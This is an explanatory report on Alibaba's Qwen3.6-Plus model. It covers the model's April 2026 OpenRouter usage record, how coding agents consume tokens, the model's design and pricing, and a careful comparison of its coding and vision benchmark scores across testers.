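# Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus and its April 2026 usage record on OpenRouter

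## Alibaba's Qwen models, OpenRouter and how usage is counted

Qwen3.6-Plus is a large language model that the Chinese technology company Alibaba released on 2 April 2026. Its computing arm, Alibaba Cloud (2026), presented it as a model for agentic coding and for tasks that mix text with images and video. In agentic coding, the model plans, edits files, runs commands and tries again with little human input. Two days after its release, Qwen3.6-Plus topped the daily ranking on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models from many companies. It had processed more than 1.4 trillion tokens in a day, a platform record, according to *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (CCPIT, 2026), an article on the website of China's trade-promotion council.

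A figure like that is hard to interpret without knowing how this kind of software uses a model, because the same text can count toward the total dozens of times.

### Tokens, prompts and coding agents

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. Providers meter usage and set prices in tokens. Prompt tokens are everything a request sends to the model, including the instruction, files, earlier turns of the conversation and results from tools. Output tokens are everything the model produces. OpenRouter's model pages split these into reasoning tokens, the working a model writes before it answers, and completion tokens, the answer. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic by staff of OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, instead counts reasoning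 as part of completion.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can consider in one request. Alibaba Cloud lists a default of 1 million tokens for Qwen3.6-Plus. Typical requests are far smaller. Aubakirova and colleagues reported an average prompt of just over 6,000 tokens in late 2025, though requests about code routinely exceeded 20,000.

Programs send requests to a model through an interface called an API, without a person at a chat window. A coding agent is a model plus the software around it, called a harness, which supplies tools and controls when the agent stops. Claude Code and Cline are harnesses that Alibaba Cloud lists as compatible with Qwen3.6-Plus. The harness sends the model a task and some files. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to open another file or run a test. If the model requests a tool, the harness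 runs it, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back. Each request has to include the earlier text because the model keeps no memory between requests.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a failing test. The first request contains 20,000 tokens of instructions and source files. At each step, the model writes 200 tokens and the tool returns 1,000. These numbers are invented for illustration.

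| Step | Prompt tokens sent | Output tokens | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 200 | 20,200 |
| 2 | 21,200 | 200 | 41,600 |
| 3 | 22,400 | 200 | 64,200 |
| 5 | 24,800 | 200 | 113,000 |
| 10 | 30,800 | 200 | 256,000 |

After ten steps the meter shows 256,000 tokens, all but 2,000 of them prompt tokens. The files, tool results and replies total only 31,000 tokens if each is counted once. In general, an agent that starts with C tokens of context, gains g tokens per step and takes n steps sends nC + g·n(n − 1)/2 prompt tokens. The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, which is why long tasks are so expensive. Twenty steps would send 628,000 prompt tokens, about two and a half times as many as ten steps.

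Real sessions are more lopsided than this. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs of about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. At each step, the model reread a median of about 119,000 tokens of earlier context, took in 875 new ones and produced 214. At the software company JetBrains, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* that the median call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received.

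Qwen3.6-Plus shows a milder version of the same pattern. An early count on OpenRouter's *Qwen3.6 Plus (free)* page gave 37.6 billion prompt tokens, 359 million reasoning tokens and 240 million completion tokens, or about 63 input tokens for every output token. The platform's average in late 2025 was closer to 15 to one. The higher ratio suggests that people used the model for agents, long documents or both, but it isn't enough to determine which.

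When a customer sends the same context again, providers reread a processed copy they have kept, a practice called caching, and charge roughly a tenth of the normal rate. Caching does not shorten the prompt. The discount is one reason a model's list price, the posted price per million tokens, can differ a good deal from its effective price, the average that customers pay. Zhu and colleagues estimated that, even at the discount, rereading made up 59.5% of the cost of their sessions, against 11.2% for everything the models wrote.

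A token total is a poor guide to how much work the user got done. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, and accuracy tended to level off or fall in the more expensive runs, where agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 engineers at one company for five weeks. When an engineer's token use doubled from one week to another, the number of commits (saved changes to the code) rose by only about 10%. Commit counts may leave out some real work, since the company's technical staff also reported using agents for research, analysis and planning.

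### Qwen before April 2026

Qwen is Alibaba's family of language models, launched in April 2023 under the name Tongyi Qianwen. It is known mainly for its open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A proprietary model is available only through its maker's services or hosts the maker licenses. Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026) reported over a billion downloads of the open Qwen models and more than 200,000 derivative models built on them.

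Qwen models were already popular on OpenRouter too. Aubakirova and colleagues counted 5.59 trillion tokens processed by Qwen models on the platform between November 2024 and November 2025. Among makers of open models, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had more, with 14.37 trillion. Qwen3.6-Plus's record of 1.4 trillion tokens in one day is about a quarter of Qwen's total for that year.

Qwen3.5, the generation before Qwen3.6, arrived in February 2026. In *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the Qwen3.5 models exceptionally good, though he said he had not spent enough time with them. The first and largest open model had 397 billion parameters. It used a mixture-of-experts design, which passes each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, so each token used only 17 billion parameters. Seven smaller models followed, the smallest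 with 0.8 billion parameters. Alibaba also sold access to Qwen3.5-Plus. In a post that Willison quoted, Lin Junyang, the Qwen team's technical lead, described it as a hosted version of the 397-billion model with a context window extended from 256,000 tokens to 1 million. Customers could therefore also download the model behind Qwen3.5-Plus. Qwen3.6-Plus, by contrast, was proprietary, though Alibaba promised to make selected smaller Qwen3.6 models open.

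The team lost its leader between the two releases. Lin announced his resignation on X in the early hours of 4 March, two days after the last of the small Qwen3.5 models came out. Zhang (2026), in *Qwen AI Head Quits*, counted him as the third senior figure to leave Qwen that year. Hui Binyuan, who had led work on its coding models, had joined Meta by January, and Yu Bowen, who ran post-training (the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour), left around the same time as Lin. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, addressed an emergency staff meeting on the afternoon of 4 March, according to a Chinese press report that Willison translated.

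Accounts of the cause differ. Caixin Global reported disagreements over strategy and how to organise the laboratory. It said Lin wanted to keep initial training and post-training together and to give the Qwen team more control of its computing infrastructure. Willison suspected a reorganisation that put a recruit from Google's Gemini team in charge, but had not confirmed it. Alibaba said it would keep supporting large models and its open-source strategy.

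In this context, Caixin Global's *Alibaba Releases Qwen 3.6-Plus AI Model With Enhanced Coding Capabilities* (2026), published on release day, described Alibaba as trying to "regain momentum" against rivals such as ByteDance and DeepSeek. By then Alibaba had regrouped its AI teams under a unit called Alibaba Token Hub. The new model came out only four weeks after Lin left, so much of the work on it probably predates the departures, which makes it weak evidence of how the team fared without him.

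### OpenRouter and its rankings

OpenRouter began in early 2023. A developer connects a program to its API once and then names a model in each request. OpenRouter forwards the request to a provider, which may be the model's maker or another company that hosts it, and tries a different provider if the first one fails. Switching models can be as simple as changing that name, which helps explain why a new release can climb the rankings within days.

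OpenRouter has grown very fast from the little over 1 trillion tokens a day it handled in late November 2025. By August 2026, when the payments company Stripe agreed to buy it, OpenRouter (2026) reported more than 10 trillion a day, across over 400 models and for more than 10 million developers and companies. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reported 210 trillion for the week to 22 November 2026, or 30 trillion a day. At that rate of growth, a record in absolute tokens is unlikely to last long.

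OpenRouter charges a fee of about 5% on the money that passes through it. According to OpenRouter's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, customers buy credits, each request draws on them at the provider's own price, and OpenRouter charges its fee when it sells the credits. In December 2025 the fee was 5.5%, with a minimum of 80 cents. The standard rate was the same in November 2026, when OpenRouter's *Pricing* page also listed 8% for a business plan. Customers who use their own account with a provider pay OpenRouter 5% of the list price once their use passes $25,000 a month.

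Some models also have a free variant, listed separately at zero price. OpenRouter limits users to 50 free requests a day, or 1,000 if they have bought at least ten credits. These requests use no credit, so they bring in no fee of their own, but their tokens still count toward the rankings.

The customers are mostly people who build software. Stripe named as customers the chip designer NVIDIA, the video-call company Zoom and Lovable, which makes an AI tool for building apps. More than half of usage in the 2025 study came from outside the United States, based on billing addresses. Programming rose from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to over 50% by the end of the year. Coding agents send many tokens, so this shift favours any model they adopt.

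According to its *LLM Rankings* page, OpenRouter adds up each model's prompt and completion tokens by calendar day in Coordinated Universal Time, leaves out requests that users or apps keep private, and ranks every variant separately. Two versions of Qwen3.6 Plus therefore held separate places in the weekly ranking shown on 8 April 2026. Qwen3.6 Plus (free) was first with 6.27 trillion tokens, and Qwen3.6 Plus Preview (free), an earlier version, was fifth with 1.18 trillion. OpenRouter warns that the rankings measure adoption, not quality, and that token volume is not a count of requests, users or money spent. Token counts also vary between models because they split the same text into tokens differently and some write more than others.

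OpenRouter's ranking does not count traffic that bypasses the platform. In the article that introduced the *State of AI* study, Aubakirova and Midha (2025), whose firm is an investor in OpenRouter, compared OpenRouter's 1 trillion tokens a day with roughly 8.6 trillion a day on OpenAI's own API in October 2025. For Alibaba, the ranking leaves out use of Qwen3.6-Plus through Qwen Chat and through Model Studio, the company's cloud platform for AI developers. It also leaves out downloaded Qwen models that companies run on their own machines. Aubakirova and colleagues consider the resulting gap largest for small models, which users most often host themselves.

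## Qwen3.6-Plus as a coding agent: design, price and test results

Qwen3.6-Plus takes in text, images and video and produces only text. Its context window of 1,000,000 tokens holds about 1,500 A4 pages, according to *Qwen3.6 Plus*, a profile by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Alibaba Cloud's documentation page, *qwen3.6-plus*, lists separate limits of 991,808 tokens for input, 65,536 for the answer and 81,920 for reasoning. Coding agents rarely need that much room, as the median step that Zhu and colleagues logged would fill about an eighth of the window.

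### Reasoning and price

The model can reason before it answers, and developers can turn reasoning on or off for each request with a setting called enable_thinking. Qwen's developer guide includes sample code that uses this setting with qwen3.6-plus. Alibaba Cloud lists different input limits for the two modes. Turning reasoning off saves time and output tokens but usually lowers accuracy on hard problems.

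Another setting, preserve_thinking, controls whether old reasoning stays in the conversation. It is off by default, according to Alibaba Cloud's release post, *Qwen3.6-Plus*, so the model keeps only the reasoning it has produced since the user's latest message. An agent that runs thirty commands to carry out one instruction can use its reasoning throughout, but loses it once the user replies with a correction. Alibaba recommends turning the setting on for agents and says this can lower total token use, because the model has less to work out again. The old reasoning also adds prompt tokens to every later request, so the saving will depend on the task.

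On OpenRouter the model costs $0.325 per million input tokens and $1.95 per million output tokens. A ten-step repair job that sends 254,000 prompt tokens and produces 2,000 output tokens would cost about 8.6 cents, nearly all of it for input. The effective input price is $0.175 per million, about what customers would pay if half their input came from the cache.

Alibaba's own API costs more, at $0.50 per million input tokens and $3.00 per million output tokens. In Beijing, Alibaba Cloud lists 2 yuan per million input tokens and 12 yuan per million output tokens for requests of up to 256,000 input tokens. For longer requests, both rates quadruple in Beijing, while in Singapore the input rate quadruples and the output rate doubles.

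### How the design lowers the cost of long inputs

OpenRouter says Qwen3.6-Plus combines linear attention with a sparse mixture-of-experts. Linear attention slows the growth in compute as inputs get longer, while mixture-of-experts reduces the compute needed for each token at any input length.

Attention is the part of a language model that lets each token use information from earlier ones. In ordinary attention, a layer turns every token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, including its own. The better the match, the more of that token's value goes into the result. The first token needs one comparison, the second needs two, and an input of n tokens needs n(n + 1)/2 in total, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The layer also stores every key and value, so its memory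 use grows in proportion to the input's length.

Linear attention replaces the comparisons with a running summary. In the simplest version, the result for token t is the sum, over every token j so far, of v(j) × [k(j) · q(t)], where q, k and v are the query, key and value and the dot product measures the match. The query q(t) is the same in every term, so it can move outside the sum, leaving a sum of products of values and keys. This sum is a fixed-size grid of numbers, S. For each new token, the layer adds one product to S and then applies S to the query. The work per token stays constant, so the total work grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Ordinary attention doesn't allow this shortcut because it puts the match scores through a nonlinear function before using them.

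| Input tokens | Comparisons in one ordinary layer | Updates in one linear layer |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 50 million | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | about 5 billion | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 500 billion | 1,000,000 |

An update in a linear attention layer takes much more arithmetic than a comparison in an ordinary one, so linear attention gains little on short texts. But as a text grows from 10,000 to 1,000,000 tokens, the ordinary layer's work grows 10,000-fold, while the linear layer's grows 100-fold.

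The drawback is that S has a fixed size. As more text goes in, details blur together, and a model that relied on S alone might fail to recall the exact name of a variable from 300,000 tokens back. Hybrid designs keep ordinary attention in some layers for this kind of lookup. Computation still grows quadratically with input length, but only in those layers. If a quarter of the layers used ordinary attention, attention over a very long input would take a little over a quarter as much computation as it would if all of them did.

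The design of Qwen3.6-Plus may resemble that of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much smaller open-weight relative. The smaller model uses Gated Delta Networks, according to *Qwen3.6*, a guide from SGLang, a project that makes software for running models. These networks are a form of linear attention in which old entries in S can fade and new ones can overwrite them. Unsloth's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-MTP-GGUF*, which reproduces Alibaba's description of the model, also lists some ordinary attention layers.

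Most of a model's parameters are outside attention, in networks that process each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model splits these into many small networks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts, and the model runs only the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those that scored higher. Unsloth lists 256 experts for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each token passes through eight that the router picks and one that always runs. This uses about 3 billion of the 35 billion parameters, so each token needs roughly a tenth of the arithmetic that using all of them would require. The computer must still hold all 35 billion in memory.

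Alibaba has not disclosed Qwen3.6-Plus's parameter count, as Artificial Analysis notes. Alibaba also has not said whether the model is the same size as Qwen3.5-Plus, and the release post does not give the number of experts, the share of ordinary attention layers or the training data. The higher prices for long requests would fit a design that keeps some ordinary attention, but Alibaba could also have commercial reasons for them.

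### A repair across several files

Alibaba promotes Qwen3.6-Plus for "repository-level" engineering, meaning work that involves a software project's whole collection of files. According to Alibaba Cloud, the model manages the full loop from breaking down the objective to the final refinements. Suppose an online shop's order export breaks whenever a customer's name contains a comma, and a developer asks an agent to fix it. A successful run might go like this:

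1. The model breaks down the goal. It needs to find the code that writes the export, reproduce the fault, correct it and check that nothing depends on the old format.
2. It searches the project for the export code and reads the files that turn up.
3. It writes a short test with a customer called "Lee, Ana" and runs it. The test fails, which confirms the fault.
4. It edits the export code to put quotation marks around names.
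5. It runs all the project's tests. The new test passes, but an old one now fails because the code that imports orders splits every line at each comma, even inside quotation marks.
6. It reads the import code, corrects that too and runs the tests again. They all pass, and it reports what it changed.

The developer never mentioned the import code. A model that read only the export file could have written a sensible fix that broke another part of the shop. A large context window helps because it can hold both files and the test results, but the model still has to open the right files and interpret the failed test correctly.

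Besides Cline and Anthropic's Claude Code, Alibaba made the model work with Kilo Code, OpenCode, OpenClaw (an open-source agent that people run on their own machines) and its own Qwen Code. This was fairly simple because Alibaba Cloud accepts requests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats. To run Qwen3.6-Plus in Claude Code, a developer changes the web address, access key and model name.

### SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench

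SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems that users reported in real software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Human experts checked that each problem was clear and solvable. The model receives the project and the report and must write a patch that passes the project's tests. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from a company that tests models independently, gives Qwen3.6-Plus a score of 73.4%.

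Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks that a model must complete by typing commands into a computer. They range from system administration to training other models. One example in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* is to train a text classifier on Yelp reviews. The classifier must take up less than 150 megabytes and score at least 0.62 on reviews it has not seen. A model gets credit for a task only if it passes every check.

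Alibaba reported 78.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 61.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Outside testers used different set-ups:

| Test | Tester | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Alibaba | Own harness, with command line and file-editing tools | 78.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Vals AI | mini-SWE-agent, command line only | 73.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Alibaba | Terminus 2, three hours per task | 61.6% |
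| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Vals AI | Terminus 2, with its usual time limits | 53.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Artificial Analysis, as listed by OpenRouter | Not listed | 61.4% |

The gap on SWE-bench is 27 problems out of 500. The harness probably explains much of it. Alibaba's harness gave the model special tools for editing files, while Vals AI's required it to make every edit with general-purpose commands. Other models' scores fell by similar amounts. In its description of another model, Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen reported 80.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 76.2% for the open model behind Qwen3.5-Plus. Vals AI measured both about five points lower, at 76.4% and 71.2%. Qwen3.6-27B fell by seven points, from 77.2% to 70.0%. Qwen3.6-Plus was two to three points behind Claude Opus 4.5 in both sets of results, so Alibaba's claim that it closely matched the leaders at repairing code holds up, at least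 against that model.

Qwen3.6-Plus succeeded mostly on shorter jobs. In Vals AI's breakdown, it solved 86% of the problems that would take a person under 15 minutes, 71% of those that would take 15 minutes to an hour and 38% of those that would take one to four hours. It solved none of the three longest. Claude Opus 4.5's results were similar, at 88%, 75%, 40% and none.

Qwen3.6-Plus's higher token use partly offset its low token price. It used an average of 1.67 million tokens per problem, at a cost of $0.87, while Claude Opus 4.5 used 1.04 million, at a cost of $1.05. MiniMax-M2.5, another Chinese model, scored slightly higher than Qwen3.6-Plus, at 74.2%, and cost $0.46 per problem. These costs are based on Alibaba's own API, so Qwen3.6-Plus would compare better at OpenRouter's lower rates.

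### Why the Terminal-Bench scores disagree

Neither the harness nor the change of version explains the gap between Alibaba's and Vals AI's results on Terminal-Bench. Both used the Terminus 2 harness. Terminal-Bench (2026) describes fixes to 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.1, and most of the agents in the comparison scored higher after the fixes, by as much as 12.1 points. Some tasks needed fixing because outside software had changed since the benchmark came out. Others gave agents too little computing power or had instructions that didn't match the tests. In one task, the instructions specified a query in one dialect of the database language SQL, but the tests checked for another.

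The gains were smaller in Vals AI's own tests. Seven models appear both in its top nine for *Terminal-Bench 2.0* and in its results for version 2.1. Five scored higher on 2.1, by up to 6.7 points, one scored the same and one dropped by 2.2 points. If Qwen3.6-Plus also did better on 2.1, as most of these models did, Vals AI would have scored it a little below 53.2% on 2.0, which is further from Alibaba's figure.

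Time is a more likely cause. Alibaba Cloud allowed three hours per task, with 32 processor cores and 48 gigabytes of memory, and averaged five runs. Vals AI kept to the standard limits. Qwen3.6-Plus writes about 52 tokens a second on OpenRouter, so one maximum-length stretch of reasoning would take 26 minutes. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found that time limits could matter a great deal. When they moved the same OpenAI model from OpenAI's Codex harness to Terminus 2, accuracy fell by as much as 29.9 points, and a larger budget for each task closed the gap. They concluded that the model had been running out of time rather than losing ability.

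An experiment log on the model-sharing site Hugging Face is consistent with this. A smaller Qwen model came close to its published Terminal-Bench score when given 24 processor cores and 12 times the normal time limit. Some tasks ran for 8 to 14 hours or got stuck. The log covers only a few runs of a different model, so it is weak evidence.

Settings may also have contributed. Alibaba ran its tests at a temperature of 1.0, while Vals AI's *Qwen 3.6 Plus* (2026) lists 0.7. A higher temperature makes the choice of each token more random. Vals AI also turned on preserve_thinking for agent tests of Qwen3.6-27B (*Qwen 3.6 27B*, 2026), but doesn't mention it for Qwen3.6-Plus. If Vals AI left it off, Qwen3.6-Plus ran without an option that Alibaba recommends for agent work.

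Artificial Analysis' 61.4% and Alibaba's 61.6% aren't directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis used the version on which most agents score higher. Its score is still eight points above Vals AI's on that same version, so the two independent testers differed about as much as Alibaba and Vals AI did. The effect of the harness can also reverse from one set of tests to another. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored five points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2 on the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard, but 19 points lower in Codex in Vals AI's tests.

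A lead of a few points therefore means little when the scores come from different testers. Rankings within one set of tests are more reliable. Buchanan and colleagues compared the rankings of 19 agents on the two versions of Terminal-Bench and found them almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means the same order.

These coding scores are weak evidence of how well the model uses its million-token window, because Alibaba limited it to 200,000 tokens of context on SWE-bench and 256,000 on Terminal-Bench.

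### Tests with whole programs

Qwen3.6-Plus did much worse on tests that required it to write an entire working program than on tests of repairing one fault, where most of the program stays the same.

In Vibe Code Bench, the model has up to five hours to build a web application from a non-technical description less than a page long. One example is a social network where people post short messages, follow each other and search for users. A second AI agent then opens the finished application in a browser and works through sequences of actions, such as signing up, writing a post and logging out. A sequence passes if at least 90% of its steps work, and the score is the share of sequences that pass, averaged across 50 applications (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, *Vibe Code Bench*, 2026).

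Qwen3.6-Plus scored 25.6% on Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench*, compared with 20.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15.7% for Qwen3.5-Plus. Each application took it an average of 38 minutes and cost $5.45. An AI judge graded the applications, which makes the scores less certain. Tran and colleagues found that some pairs of possible judges agreed on 94% of individual steps, but others agreed on only 32%. The same judge graded every model, so the comparisons between models are more reliable than the exact percentages.

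Code Migration requires a model to rewrite a working program in another language. In the main part, the model translates each of 30 open-source command-line programs into four other languages. It also translates ten programs into Java from COBOL, an old language that many banks still depend on. The model works offline, and its score is the share of hidden tests that the new programs pass. Vals AI's *Code Migration* gives Qwen3.6-Plus 11.1% overall and 14.4% on the command-line programs. Since those programs make up three-quarters of the overall score, its COBOL score must have been about 1%.

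ProgramBench gives the model a finished program that it can run but not inspect, along with instructions for using it. The model has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small utilities to the video software FFmpeg and the database SQLite, with a median of 770 hidden tests each. A task counts as solved only if every test passes. OpenRouter lists a score of 0.0% for Qwen3.6-Plus, from a run by Vals AI.

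That score of zero doesn't separate Qwen3.6-Plus from much stronger models. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models in May 2026, and none fully solved a single task. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. The other two tests did separate Qwen3.6-Plus from stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was available before Qwen3.6-Plus, scored 51.5% on Vibe Code Bench and 39.9% on Code Migration.

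Alibaba called the release "a massive capability upgrade over its predecessor". The improvement was about ten points on Vibe Code Bench but only 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. On Vals AI's broader April index, which also covers fields such as finance and law, Qwen3.6-Plus scored 58.8%, slightly below Qwen3.5-Plus at 59.1%.

All these results soon became outdated. By September 2026 the best model scored 97% on SWE-bench Verified, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models on it because so many scored well. The top model on Vibe Code Bench reached 93.8% in November.

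### The rivals in Alibaba's tables

Alibaba's release tables compared Qwen3.6-Plus with Claude Opus 4.5. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Qwen3.6-Plus scored 61.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 59.3%, a difference equivalent to about two of the 89 tasks. AI Productivity based its headline on this result, *Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-Plus Beats Claude 4.5 Opus on Terminal Coding Benchmarks*.

Newer models were already available before Alibaba's release. Tran and colleagues had tested Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a March paper. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Vals AI measured 64.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 67.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both scores are higher than Alibaba's own figure for Qwen3.6-Plus, even though Alibaba allowed more time. They make the release post's claim to have set "a new state-of-the-art standard" in coding hard to defend.

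Some of the comparisons with Claude Opus 4.5 were also uneven. For NL2Repo, a test of building a project from a written description, Alibaba Cloud took Claude's score from the official leaderboard but ran the other models itself in Claude Code. For SkillsBench, Claude's score covered 87 tasks, while the other models' scores covered 78. Alibaba also corrected some faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder counterpart to SWE-bench Verified, and reran every model on the new version. This makes the comparison fair within Alibaba's table, but the scores are hard to compare with those published elsewhere. Two more tests, QwenClawBench and QwenWebBench, were Alibaba's own and not yet public. Alibaba disclosed all of this in notes beneath the tables.

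The choice of an older Claude mattered much more on some tests than others. Vals AI scored Claude Opus 4.6 only 1.8 points above Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, so using the newer model would have changed little there. But on Vibe Code Bench, Opus 4.6 scored 53.5% with reasoning on, more than double the score of either Opus 4.5 or Qwen3.6-Plus.

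## Qwen3.6-Plus working from images: screenshots, designs, documents and video

Alibaba also promotes Qwen3.6-Plus for visual coding, in which a developer supplies a screenshot, a hand-drawn wireframe (a rough plan of a page) or a finished design, and the model writes code for the interface shown. Alibaba Cloud's press release says the model can "instantly generate functional frontend code" from any of these, meaning code for the part of a website or app that users see and click. The release post more cautiously describes "gradually closing the loop" between understanding an interface, writing its code and revising it with tools.

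### From picture to code

Qwen describes the smaller Qwen3.6-27B as a language model with a vision encoder, and Qwen3.6-Plus probably works similarly. A vision encoder cuts an image into small squares and turns each one into a list of numbers. It also mixes in information from other squares, so the numbers for the corner of a button partly reflect the rest of the button. The results enter the language model as tokens, in the same sequence as the words of the request.

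If each token covered 32 by 32 pixels, a 1,280 by 960 pixel screenshot would take 40 × 30 = 1,200 tokens. A four-pixel gap would fill only a small part of one token, which is one reason models misjudge fine spacing.

The model then writes the page one token at a time, using both the image and the code it has written so far. It has to infer the layout, the components and the wording together. Most pages need HTML for the content, CSS for the appearance and JavaScript for the behaviour.

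A coding agent can check the result. The harness opens the page in a browser and sends a screenshot to the model, which compares it with the original and edits the code. *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026) uses a vision model as a judge for this step. The judge reads the task, looks at the screenshot and scores the page from 1 to 10 on how well it meets the requirements and on its visual design. A judge that sees only a screenshot can't tell whether the buttons on the page work.

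### From a wireframe to a booking page

Suppose the owner of a bicycle repair shop sketches a booking page on paper. The shop's name is at the top left, with three short horizontal lines at the top right. Below is a large box with a cross through it, then two boxes marked "Name" and "Date" and a small one marked "Book". An agent might proceed like this:

1. The model reads the words and recognises two drawing conventions. A crossed box stands for a picture, and three lines stand for a menu.
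2. It works out that the page has a header, a picture and a form with two fields and a button.
3. It writes the code, with a calendar for the date and a grey rectangle where the picture will go.
4. The harness renders the page. The form stretches across the whole window, although in the sketch it takes up about half the width.
5. The model narrows the form and renders the page again. It now looks like the sketch.

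The page may still be wrong in ways that the sketch can't reveal:

| Part of the sketch | What the model writes | What it has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the fields | A space of 16 pixels | The intended spacing, since hand-drawn gaps are uneven |
| Three lines | A menu icon | What the menu contains when it opens |
| "Date" box | A calendar | Which days the shop is closed or full |
| "Book" button | A button that shows a thank-you message | Where the booking goes, and what happens if it fails |

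Spacing is the easiest of these to fix when the original is a finished design, because the agent can compare the two images. Hidden states are harder because the drawing doesn't show the open menu or the error message, so the model must leave them out or invent them. The problem in the last row is the most serious, since a page could match the sketch perfectly and still lose every booking.

Qwen3.6-Plus accepts video, so a screen recording would settle some of these questions. *AnimWeb-Bench* (2026) tests models on writing animated webpages from videos, which show motion that a still image can't. *InterWebCoder* (2026) instead trains a model with tests that run the page, so the page has to work as well as look right.

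### Documents, photographs and video

Alibaba's other claims about vision cover dense documents, physical scenes and long videos. *Qwen3.6-Plus Benchmark*, a post by Super Jarvis on the developer site DEV Community, copies many of the scores from Alibaba's release table. The VideoMME score comes from CometAPI, which sells access to AI models and attributes the score to Qwen's official evaluations.

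| Test | What the model does | Alibaba's score |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU | Answers college-level questions about charts, diagrams and other images | 86.0 |
| RealWorldQA | Answers questions about photographs of everyday scenes | 85.4 |
| OmniDocBench 1.5 | Converts document pages into text, tables and formulas | 91.2 |
| CC-OCR | Reads text in photographs and documents | 83.4 |
| AI2D | Answers questions about school science diagrams | 94.4 |
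| CountBench | Counts objects in a picture | 97.6 |
| SimpleVQA | Answers short factual questions about images | 67.3 |
| VideoMME, with subtitles | Answers questions about videos | 87.8 |

In the same evaluations, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 85.7 on OmniDocBench and 86.0 on VideoMME. Qwen3.6-Plus therefore led clearly on documents and slightly on video. Super Jarvis noted, however, that other models in Alibaba's table did better on MMMU and SimpleVQA.

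Qwen3.6-Plus's document score of 91.2 may not carry over to crumpled receipts and phone photos. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tested two smaller Qwen3.6 models on clean, degraded and real-world pages. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 87.4 on the clean pages and 84.1 on the degraded ones, but only 54.3 on the real-world set. Nearly all of that last drop came from one of the score's three components, which fell to 6.4 out of 100 while the other two stayed near 78. A drop limited to one component could be a problem with the output format. The older and smaller Qwen3.5-9B avoided it and scored 81.4 on the real-world pages. These results don't measure Qwen3.6-Plus directly, but they are a good reason to try it on real scans before relying on its score.

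The only outside result for Qwen3.6-Plus on office documents is a score of 68.0%, listed on OpenRouter, on MortgageTax, a Vals AI test in which models read images of tax certificates. MortgageTax scores mistakes differently from the test on which the model scored 91.2, so the gap between the two results is hard to interpret.

The video score has a different weakness, because subtitles let the model answer some questions from the dialogue without using the picture. Long videos also use much of the context window. If software sampled one frame per second at 250 tokens each, an hour of video would take 900,000 tokens, close to the model's limit and well into Alibaba's higher price band. Sampling fewer frames uses fewer tokens, but the model may then miss something that lasts only a second or two.

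### Two scores on MMMU-Pro

The best outside evidence on how the model reasons about images comes from *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a harder version of MMMU. *MMMU-Pro* removes questions that a model could answer from the text alone, adds more wrong answers to choose from, and includes a version in which the question is part of the image. Leading models did far worse on it than on the original.

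OpenRouter lists two results for Qwen3.6-Plus, 78.0% from Artificial Analysis and 84.2% from Vals AI. The number of answer options probably explains much of the difference. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies ten options per question, while Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026) describes four.

Fewer options make guessing more successful. If the model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest at random, its score with four options is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 84.2% means k is about 79%. With ten options, the same model would score 79% plus a tenth of the remaining 21%, or about 81%. Guessing would therefore account for roughly three of the six points. The additional wrong answers could account for more, because a model that can rule out three options may still choose one of the other six.

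The testers' settings differed as well. Vals AI ran models at a temperature of 0 and capped reasoning models at 16,384 output tokens. Artificial Analysis normally uses a temperature of 0.6 for reasoning models and allows the longest output the model's maker permits. A tighter cap should lower a score, so it can't explain why Vals AI's was higher. Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap, since Vals AI put the standard deviation of its scores at about one point.

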